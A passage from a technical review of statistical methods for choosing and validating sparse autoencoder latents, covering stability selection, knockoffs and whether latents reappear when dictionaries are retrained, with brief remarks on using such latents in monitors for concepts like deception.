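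The remedy is to resample templates instead of prompts, so that each half-sample contains all the prompts from ten templates and none from the other ten. Other groups can be resampled whole in the same way, such as the harmful and harmless versions of one request, several turns of one conversation, or many tokens from one prompt. Selection frequencies will usually fall, but they will better reflect how often the feature would be picked again from new data.

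Small changes of wording do not always matter. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied latents for whether a question is answerable and tried five variants of the prompt template on one set of questions. The variants had little effect on either the latents or probes trained on the full activations. This is good evidence that these latents are robust to changes of template, but the test measured their performance, not their rank. Performance is more likely to stay steady than rank, because two latents can both keep performing well and still swap places.

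### Scoring a latent on the data that selected it

The top latent's score will also be too high on average if it is measured on the same sample used to pick it. The latent scored highest on that sample partly because it is good and partly by chance.

The size of the bias depends on how many latents are close competitors. If 16,384 latents each fire on a random half of the prompts, regardless of the label, the best of them will have an accuracy of about 64% on 200 prompts. The best of a million would have about 67%. On new prompts, all of them would drop to 50%. With only a few strong candidates, the bias is much smaller. For A and B with 200 examples, the winner's expected correlation is 0.603, barely above A's true 0.60. Inflated scores are therefore most likely for weakly represented concepts, where thousands of latents compete and none stands out.

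Sample splitting avoids selection bias by selecting the latent on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Any threshold for flagging a prompt should be set on the selection data, as should every other choice that depends on the results, such as the layer, the dictionary or the selection rule. If a researcher tries eight layers and reports the one with the best held-out accuracy, they have used the held-out set for selection, and the reported accuracy is biased too. Prompts built from the same template must also stay on the same side of the split.

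Splitting the data makes selection less reliable because it leaves fewer prompts to select on. With 200 prompts, using only 100 for selection raises the chance of picking B from 21% to 29%. Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully. It sets aside one part for scoring, runs the entire selection on the rest, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. Each round may pick a different latent, so the score measures the selection procedure rather than any single latent. *RobustModelMaker* combines nested cross-validation with stability selection.

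Stability selection still needs a held-out test. Werner criticises the standard method because it combines models from many subsamples but never checks the result on new data. He instead chooses how many variables to keep, or which threshold to use, by measuring prediction error on a separate validation set. Because that set is used to make the choice, a fair final score requires a third set.

### Stable and wrong

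Resampling cannot reveal a flaw that every resample shares. In the earlier example of a dataset whose harmful requests tend to mention weapons, suppose that 80 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones mention them. A latent that fires exactly when a prompt mentions weapons is then right 80% of the time. Suppose another latent tracks harmful intent regardless of topic and is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the weapons latent scores higher in about 88% of samples of 200 requests and 99.6% of samples of 1,000, so collecting more data from this source makes the wrong choice more stable.

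*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) studies this problem for methods that choose SAE latents with the Lasso. It cites earlier work on political speech in which language about national parks predicted a speaker's party. The topic isn't partisan in itself, but public land is spread unevenly across states. A latent for national parks could have a selection frequency of 100% on such data yet reveal little about political belief.

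Their main remedy is to compare documents within groups that share a potentially misleading property, such as topic. The researcher subtracts each group's average from both the latent's activation and the label, then runs the Lasso on what remains, with extra weight on small groups. In the weapons example, the weapons latent is constant within each topic, so it is zero everywhere after the subtraction. The latent for harmful intent still varies with the label, so the Lasso selects it.

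Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that they knew the true differences between two sets of documents. In the hardest test, the differences lay in topics that were rare in one of the sets. The ordinary Lasso recovered them with an F1 score of 0.23, the same as random selection. The grouped and reweighted version scored 0.53, and a method that was given the right answers scored 0.68. The grouped and reweighted version fails when a difference reverses direction from one group to another. In that case, only a second variant, which lets each latent's coefficient vary by group, recovered the differences.

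Both variants depend on the researcher suspecting the right property. Grouping also requires both harmful and harmless examples in each group. If every request about weapons in the dataset is harmful, the researcher has to find harmless ones elsewhere.

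## What counts as a wrong pick when several features carry the same signal?

When several latents carry the same signal, the selection rule picks different ones in different resamples, so each latent's selection frequency can be low even though the rule picks one that carries the signal every time.

### Vote splitting

Suppose latents A, B and C are near-duplicates, and a one-latent search over 100 half-samples picks A 40 times, B 35 times and C 25 times. No latent reaches a 60% threshold, so stability selection returns nothing. The stability index of Nogueira and colleagues is 0.34, which counts as poor. Three unrelated latents could produce the same numbers, so a researcher has to check how strongly the latents correlate before interpreting a low selection frequency as disagreement.

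*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proved that splitting selections between near-copies can rank variables in the wrong order. In its example, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, more weakly, on an observed one. The data also contain two slightly noisy copies of the hidden variable. In large samples, the Lasso usually selects one of the copies first, with each equally likely, and the weaker variable second. Each copy's selection frequency therefore approaches 50% and the weaker variable's approaches 100%, although either copy alone predicts the outcome better. The proof covers only a narrow range of signal strengths.

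Their simulations show the same effect in a larger problem, with 200 examples and 100 variables. Ten variables were close copies of a strong hidden signal, ten carried weaker signals and 80 were noise. Stability selection often ranked the copies below the weaker variables, and for most list lengths it predicted worse than the plain Lasso. Its lists were also the most stable at most lengths, because it consistently left the copies out.

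Lowering the threshold to 20% would let A, B and C through, but the usual bound on false picks requires a threshold above 50%. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) suggests looking at which variables the Lasso selects together. Runs that allow several variables will often include both A and B if each carries signal the other lacks, but most will include only one if the two are interchangeable. A search limited to one latent can't distinguish these cases.

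### Two meanings of "false"

Whether picking B instead of A is a mistake depends on how a false pick is defined. Under a marginal definition, a latent is a false pick if it is unrelated to the label on its own. Under a conditional definition, it is a false pick if it adds no information about the label once all the other candidate latents are known. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses the conditional definition and calls such a variable "null". In linear and logistic regression, a null variable is one whose true coefficient is zero, provided no variable can be predicted perfectly from the others.

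In the earlier example with y = x1 + x2, the proxy x3 has a correlation of 0.85 with y, so it is a correct pick on the marginal definition. It is a wrong pick on the conditional definition because x1 and x2 already determine y. The definitions can also disagree the other way. Suppose two latents each fire on a random half of prompts, and the label is positive when exactly one of them fires. Neither latent correlates with the label, but together they determine it.

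The conditional definition has a weakness when features are exact copies. If A and B always have the same activation, neither adds information once the other is known, so both are null, even if they are the only latents that carry the concept. If B is instead A plus a tiny amount of irrelevant noise, A is relevant and B is null, but no realistic sample would be enough to tell which is which.

*False Variable Selection Rates in Regression* (G'Sell, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2013) proposes comparing each pick only with the other variables on the selected list. The first of several near-duplicates then counts as correct, and any further ones add little or nothing. This suits a researcher who wants a short list for detection. But when the list has only one latent, any latent that correlates with the label counts as correct, so x3 would pass.

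The choice of definition can change the error rate a great deal. *Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection* (2024) simulated 600 examples of 200 variables, 20 of them relevant, and counted a pick as false if the variable's true coefficient was zero. When neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.8, every Lasso model with competitive accuracy had a false discovery rate (the expected share of false picks among the selected variables) above 40%. Many of those false picks would probably count as correct on the marginal definition, since they correlate with relevant variables.

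*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) applies the marginal definition to SAE latents. The method records which of about 10,000 latents fire on each text, then tests each latent for a difference between two groups of texts, such as survey answers from people who did and did not receive some information. It limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. If one latent differs between the groups, its near-duplicates will usually differ too, and every latent that differs counts as a true discovery. That is reasonable for finding how two sets of texts differ, but it doesn't single out one latent.

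### Selecting groups of latents

The elastic net avoids an arbitrary choice between near-duplicates by giving them similar coefficients. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, choose the coefficients bⱼ that minimise

‖y − Σⱼ bⱼ xⱼ‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ |bⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ bⱼ²

If two latents are identical, replacing a coefficient of 1 on one of them with ½ on each leaves the λ₁ penalty unchanged but halves the λ₂ penalty. The elastic net therefore gives both the same coefficient, while the Lasso penalty is the same however the coefficient is split between them.

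When latents are similar but not identical, we can bound the difference. We centre the label and the latents, and scale each latent's activation vector to length 1. Let r be the residual and ρ the correlation between latents i and j, and suppose both latents have positive coefficients.

1. At the solution, λ₂bᵢ = xᵢ · r − λ₁/2, and the same holds for j.
2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives bᵢ − bⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ) · r / λ₂.
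3. The vector xᵢ − xⱼ has length √(2(1 − ρ)), and r is no longer than y, so |bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) ‖y‖ / λ₂.

Zou and Hastie state the bound with Σ|yᵢ| in place of ‖y‖, which makes it looser. Zhou showed in *On grouping effect of elastic net* (2013) that their bound also holds when the coefficients have different signs.

With λ₂ = 1, the bound in step 3 is 0.32‖y‖ for a correlation of 0.95 and 0.14‖y‖ for 0.99. The actual difference can be much smaller. Suppose A and B correlate 0.95 with each other, and 0.62 and 0.58 with the label. With ‖y‖ = 1 and λ₁ = 0.2, the Lasso gives coefficients of 0.52 and 0, while the elastic net gives 0.19 and 0.15. If a new sample swaps the two scores, the Lasso switches from A to B, but the elastic net keeps both. (Zou and Hastie finally multiply the coefficients by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage, which doesn't change the selection.)

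A larger λ₂ protects near-duplicates, but Zou and Hastie show that as λ₂ grows, the method also approaches a ranking of variables by their individual correlations with the outcome. That ranking puts the proxy x3 first.

Another approach forms the groups before using the labels. Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (*Correlated variables in regression*, 2012) repeatedly merge the two clusters with the highest canonical correlation, which is the largest correlation achievable between a weighted sum of one cluster's variables and a weighted sum of the other's. They then either run the Lasso on the cluster averages or use the group Lasso, which keeps or drops each cluster as a whole. Because clustering needs no labels, a researcher working with latents could cluster them using far more text than the labelled sample.

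Bühlmann and colleagues accept more irrelevant variables in return for missing fewer relevant ones. Averaging a cluster's members can still miss the cluster if they have opposite effects. When the clusters are independent and all members of a cluster correlate equally, the coefficient on the average is the sum of the members' coefficients, so effects of +1 and −1 cancel. Suppose two weapons latents usually fire together, but one fires more strongly on threats and the other on news reports. The difference between their activations might indicate harmful intent, and averaging would remove that difference.

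Clustering doesn't solve the problem of a proxy like x3 either. A common rule, single linkage, merges two clusters if any member of one correlates strongly enough with any member of the other. With a cutoff of 0.5, the two relevant variables, x1 and x2, end up in the same cluster as x3 because each correlates strongly enough with it, although they are uncorrelated with each other.

Faletto and Bien's cluster stability selection keeps the latents separate during resampling but counts how often the rule picks any member of a cluster. The cluster of A, B and C has a frequency of 100%. Shah and Samworth's bounds still apply, with clusters in place of variables. One can then represent the cluster by an unweighted average of its members, an average weighted by selection frequency, or only the member picked most often.

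| Method | Typical result for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Lasso | One of them, perhaps a different one in a new sample |
| Stability selection, 60% threshold | None |
| Elastic net | All three, with similar coefficients |
| Clustering, then Lasso on averages | The equal average of all three |
| Cluster stability selection, weighted | An average with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 |
| Cluster stability selection, sparse | A alone |

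In Faletto and Bien's simulations, both kinds of average predicted better than the single member. The weighted average did best when some copies were much noisier than others. It was also the best predictor of flowering time from 1,000 genetic markers in 1,058 samples of a small plant.

Someone who wanted one latent could use the sparse version, but the 100% frequency is for the whole cluster. A led B by only 40 picks to 35, so B could easily come out ahead in a new dataset. For a monitor, an average of the three is probably better, since it doesn't depend on which one was picked most often. But a group result doesn't support the claim that the model stores the concept in A, because the labels give no good reason to prefer A to B.

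Groups also need checking before anyone treats them as units of meaning. Block-sparse featurizers, a relative of SAEs, learn groups of directions that become active together, so one group can represent a concept with several dimensions. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows examples of such groups still mixing unrelated content. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied the whole set of latents active on a text and found that changes in this set did not match human judgments of changes in meaning. The mathematical account in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* allows one concept to correspond to several units and one unit to several concepts.

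### Model-X knockoffs, step by step

Testing whether a latent adds information requires knowing how well it would score if it added none. Candès and colleagues' method, Model-X knockoffs, uses artificial variables for this comparison:

1. For every latent, create an artificial partner, its knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. The knockoffs then have the same correlations with one another as the latents do, but add no information about the label once the latents are known.
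2. Fit one model, such as the Lasso, to the latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute Wⱼ, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff's.
4. For a null latent, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, because swapping the latent with its knockoff only flips the sign. The number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t therefore gives a cautious estimate of how many null latents have Wⱼ ≥ t.
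5. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) is at most q, and select the latents with Wⱼ ≥ t.

This procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for any sample size and any relationship between the latents and the label, provided the researcher knows the joint distribution of the latents.

The numerator in step 5 is at least 1, so with a target of q = 0.1 the procedure selects either at least ten latents or none. To test a single latent, Candès and colleagues offer the conditional randomisation test. The researcher repeatedly redraws the latent's activations from their distribution given the other latents and recomputes its score each time. The p-value is roughly the share of redraws that score at least as high as the real latent. It will be too small if the researcher used the same labels to choose the latent.

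### Why near-duplicates defeat knockoffs

A knockoff is most useful when it differs clearly from the original feature, but this is impossible when another feature nearly duplicates the original. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.95. A's knockoff must have the same correlation with B, so it must also resemble A.

For normally distributed variables with variance 1, the correlation between each variable and its knockoff is 1 − s. The equal-correlation construction uses the same s for every variable and makes it as large as possible:

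s = min(1, 2λ_min)

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For two variables with a correlation of 0.95, the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, so s is 0.1 and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.9 with its original.

Suppose the label depends only on A, with a correlation of 0.20. A's knockoff then has a correlation of 0.18 with the label and scores higher than A in about 26% of samples of 200, compared with about 2% if the knockoff were uncorrelated with A. More data would help, but a relevant latent loses much of its advantage over its knockoff when the two are this correlated.

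One such pair also affects every other latent. The smallest eigenvalue of a correlation matrix can't exceed the smallest eigenvalue of any pair's own correlation matrix, so two latents with a correlation of 0.95 limit s to at most 0.1 for the whole set. Even a latent unrelated to all the others would get a knockoff that has a correlation of at least 0.9 with it. Candès and colleagues warn that the equal-correlation construction has very low power with many variables, and they prefer constructions that allow a separate s for each variable.

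Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, show that making knockoffs as different as possible from their originals can reduce the test's power. In the two-variable example with s = 0.1, A − B equals B's knockoff minus A's knockoff, so if the label depends on A − B, a model that uses only the two knockoffs fits as well as the correct model. They also prove that when all variables have the same correlation of at least 0.5, almost every version of the test loses all its power as the problem grows.

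They propose choosing knockoffs that make it hard to reconstruct any variable from the rest, even if each knockoff then resembles its original more closely. In simulations with correlated variables, this method often found far more of the relevant variables. But no method of constructing knockoffs can add information that isn't in the data. B explains about 90% of A's variance, so measuring what A adds takes roughly ten times as many examples as it would if A were uncorrelated with B.

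### Knockoffs on sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, created normally distributed knockoffs with the equal-correlation construction, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents with W of at least 0.158. At most 11 latents could have had W of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the estimated rate to 10.1%.

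Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because controlling the false discovery rate limits errors among the selected latents but not how many relevant ones the procedure misses. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If null latents are equally likely to fall on either side, at most about 360 are null, so at least about 150 are relevant, more than the 129 selected. The true number could be much higher, because a relevant latent can also score below its knockoff.

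Many of the other 383 latents may also carry information about sentiment that another latent already provides. A latent is null here if it adds no information about sentiment beyond the other 511, so a near-duplicate of a good sentiment latent can be null and still detect sentiment well. Training a classifier on only the 383 rejected latents and testing it on new reviews would help show whether they carry such information. If they were all noise, its accuracy would be close to 50%. The study reports 77.4% accuracy on the training data but gives no result for the rejected latents alone.

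The way the study built its knockoffs probably made relevant latents harder to find. The published algorithm centres the latents but does not put them on a common scale. If the study followed it, s can't exceed twice the variance of the least variable latent, apart from a small numerical adjustment. If that variance were 0.05, a latent with a variance of 2 would have a correlation of at least 0.95 with its knockoff. The study doesn't report s. With 4,096 examples, it could still find strong signals, but it may have missed weaker ones.

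The normal approximation also casts doubt on the selected latents. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero; latent 26371, for example, ranked third but fired on only 5% of the sentences. A normally distributed knockoff takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero, so swapping it with the latent would visibly change the data. The 10% guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply. Candès and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their method tolerates an imperfectly known distribution, but small departures can matter in practice. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026), which treats rewritten texts as knockoffs, found that its signed statistics could be biased in one direction and corrected their mean before setting a threshold.

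The study kept only the 512 most active latents, so its conclusion covers just 1.6% of the dictionary. It chose them without looking at the labels, so it didn't favour latents that happened to match sentiment. But it excluded latents that fire rarely, including any that respond to a narrow kind of praise or complaint. This also changed which of the 512 count as relevant, because a proxy for an excluded sentiment latent may count as a true discovery.

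Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative W as actively misleading. But under the method's assumptions, about half of the nonzero W values for null latents should be negative by chance, and the procedure relies on this to set its threshold.

The study drew its knockoffs only once, and another random draw would give different values of W and might select different latents. Repeating the draw 100 times would show which of the 129 selections depend on the particular draw. Testing whole clusters could also separate redundancy from irrelevance, by measuring whether a group of near-duplicates adds any information that the latents outside it lack. Candès and colleagues note a similar issue in genetics, where finding a marker close to the relevant one is still useful, but researchers who count that as a success should count errors by region of the genome instead of by marker. No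 one appears to have published either a repeated-draw or a clustered version of the test for SAE latents.

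## Does the same feature come back when the dictionary is retrained?

Resampling, clustering and knockoffs work on the latents of a single dictionary, so they can't show whether a latent would come back if someone retrained the SAE with a different seed.

### Matching latents across dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 500 in another. To check whether a latent has come back, researchers compare its direction with every direction in the new dictionary. They usually count a match if the highest cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance in the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, where the best of 16,384 random directions would reach only about 0.14.

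Some researchers let several latents match the same counterpart, while others pair latents one-to-one to maximize average similarity. This choice matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and got nearly identical sets of matched latents.

The share of features that come back can depend heavily on whether their encoder weights must match as well as their directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts a latent as shared only if its direction and its encoder weights both match the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applies both this test and a direction-only test to SAEs for images of handwritten digits. About 48% of latents matched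 by direction, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test.

Latents with similar directions can also behave differently, as the shards for "the" and "whose" did. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three kinds of similarity:

- Direction similarity is the cosine between the two latents' directions.
- Activation similarity is E[fᵢfⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²]), where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the latents always fire in the same proportion and 0 if they never fire together.
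- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed.

They prove that direction similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly. Suppose one dictionary has a mathematics latent, and another has two latents with exactly the same direction, one firing on algebra and the other on geometry. Each of the two has a direction similarity of 1 with the mathematics latent. If they account for equal shares of its squared activation, each has an activation similarity of √(1/2), or 0.71, with it. If the mathematics latent is split equally among eleven latents instead, this falls to √(1/11), or 0.30. The algebra and geometry latents have a direction similarity of 1 with each other, but an activation similarity of 0 because they never fire together.

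Causal similarity depends on both activation similarity and the similarity between the two latents' directions. If the later layers of the model were linear, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after those layers transform them. Two latents that rarely fire together would then have low causal similarity, however close their directions were.

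Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a fraction. They treat each latent's share of the dictionary's total squared activation as its mass, and count latents with similar activations as close together. They then move all the mass from one dictionary to the other, keeping the average distance moved as small as possible. In one example, two dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model each had a latent that fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second but made up only 55% of the second's mass, so the second latent covered nearly everything the first did and a good deal more.

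Most published reappearance rates are based on comparing the directions of latents. A monitor, however, reads a latent's activation, so a matching direction alone doesn't guarantee that the monitor would raise the same alarms with the new dictionary.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data and changed only the random seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other dictionary. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% did. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered it. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

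A latent can have a clear meaning and still be missing when the dictionary is retrained. One Pythia latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict where it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its counterpart in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on fragments inside longer words.

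Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Comparing those dictionaries may therefore make latents look more reproducible than they are.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. The runs used the same activations in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7.

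The average rate was about 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% came back in some dictionaries but not in others.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. Automatically written descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower firing rate. These results are mildly encouraging for concepts such as deception, which are not spelling patterns, but the researchers did not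 look at latents chosen for named concepts.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
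| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active for each token, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. At similar sparsity, the ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more stable than TopK but worse at reconstruction. Greater stability didn't always come with worse reconstruction, though. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

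The unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, ten times the study's usual amount of training.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

A latent may fail to come back because the new dictionary lacks the information it carried or divides that information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They computed the main axes along which the directions of one dictionary's unstable latents vary. These axes described the unstable latents of other dictionaries almost as well as those dictionaries' own axes did. The unstable latents therefore covered much the same subspace in each dictionary, even though their individual directions changed from seed to seed.

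As with the circle of weekdays, different sets of directions can reconstruct the points in a plane equally well, so retraining the dictionary with a different seed may produce a different set.

To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional artificial activations from 100 known directions. Eighty of the directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 all lay in one plane (rank 2). Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly.

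Rotation within the plane probably doesn't explain all of this. If each dictionary had just three latents spaced evenly around the plane, with each set rotated by a random angle, a latent would still have a match above 0.7 about 76% of the time. The learned latents therefore probably also included directions from outside the plane.

The real subspace is also much larger than a plane. The unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, or about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Two dictionaries can agree on a subspace of that size and still have very different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support one mechanism for instability but don't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

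In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents each on Pythia-70M. They found that latents in crowded regions, measured by average similarity to the ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, were more likely to have a match in both of the other dictionaries. They had expected the opposite, and the subspace explanation also suggests that latents with many close neighbours should be the hardest to reproduce.

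Ranking latents by crowding alone placed a latent that came back in both above one that came back in neither 82% of the time. Ranking them by how often they fired did so only 61% of the time, and a classifier using six statistics did so 87% of the time. All six statistics come from a single training run, so a developer could use them to screen a candidate latent without retraining the SAE. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. It reached 77% on GPT-2 when the statistics were first rescaled for that model.

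When a stable latent has a match in another dictionary, the match appears to be real and not just a direction that happens to lie nearby in a crowded region. Lim and colleagues compared activations and found a median correlation of 0.90 between a stable latent and its match, but at most 0.03 for the second-closest direction in the other dictionary. The latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary also had a correlation near zero with it, so a latent in a crowded region doesn't necessarily have neighbours that activate similarly on labelled examples.

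This result doesn't rule out the subspace explanation for latents that didn't come back, because the check covered only latents that did. Lim and colleagues also trained every run on the same data in the same order, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They warn that this probably makes latents easier to match, so reappearance rates could be lower if the data order changed as well.

### The case for atomic features

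In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a model's representations may have a single correct set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M "atoms". The atoms must be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out.

From this they prove that the set is unique, apart from the order of its directions, as long as the inputs include every combination of K directions from the set at sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary with at most M directions needs more than K of them to describe some activations exactly. If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K of them for some activations.

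Their analogy is a language with a limited vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better.

The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, and real SAEs are too small to contain all of them. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a further result, the recovery principle. A dictionary of m latents with nearly the lowest possible error recovers atom i if

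pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Small dictionaries should therefore contain the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for i up to about √(m/C). Even with C equal to 1, that is only 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

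Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and allowed the larger ones more active latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they matched by activation instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

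They also trained SAEs of equal size on different collections of text, and 26–59% of directions matched, depending on the pair. Principal components, the axes of greatest variation in each collection, matched at most 15% of the time and usually about 1%, so similarity between the collections can't easily explain the SAE matches.

### Why the rates differ

The published rates measure different things:

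| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as coming back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Direction and encoder match in one other dictionary | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Direction and encoder match in one other dictionary | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Direction match in one other dictionary, on average | 75% |
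| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Direction match in at least 95% of 95 others | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Direction match in both of two others | 64% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | Direction match in all of five larger ones | 73% |

Peng and colleagues test whether the contents of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while the others compare dictionaries of the same size. The 73% amounts to about 3,000 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Most of that dictionary could change with every seed and their result would still hold. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama amounts to about 39,000 latents, far more latents than the 42% on Pythia. So the number of reproducible latents can grow with the dictionary even as their share falls, although this comparison is between different models.

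The stable share also depends on sparsity. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, it was 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Many latents in the dictionary with 256 never fired, but even among those that did, about 16% were stable. This drop is consistent with the atomic theory, which requires every set of 512 latents to be clearly distinct when K, the number of active latents per token, is 256. Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so hardly any dictionary of 8,192 latents could meet that condition.

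The plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data breaks the same condition, because any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels out. So the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover concepts that share a low-dimensional space, where that experiment found unstable latents. Peng and colleagues think curved shapes such as the circle of weekdays can also arise from atoms with correlated activations, so they don't count these shapes as evidence against the theory.

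Embedding models may also be an easier case. They summarise a whole text, whereas most SAEs for language models work on activations for single tokens, where many latents respond to spelling and punctuation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on token activations next.

The studies mostly agree that common features are easier to reproduce. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for latents that fire often, and Peng and colleagues for latents that persist across sizes. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest latents, which together supplied 10% of the squared activation, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between dictionaries. But frequency predicts reproducibility only roughly, as the 61% in Lim and colleagues' test shows. A concept such as treacherous planning is probably rare in the web text used to train most SAEs, so its latent may be less reproducible than average.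 Training on text with more examples of the concept might help.

### The amount of training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, they report how many latents had a match in the reference by both direction and encoder:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
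|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

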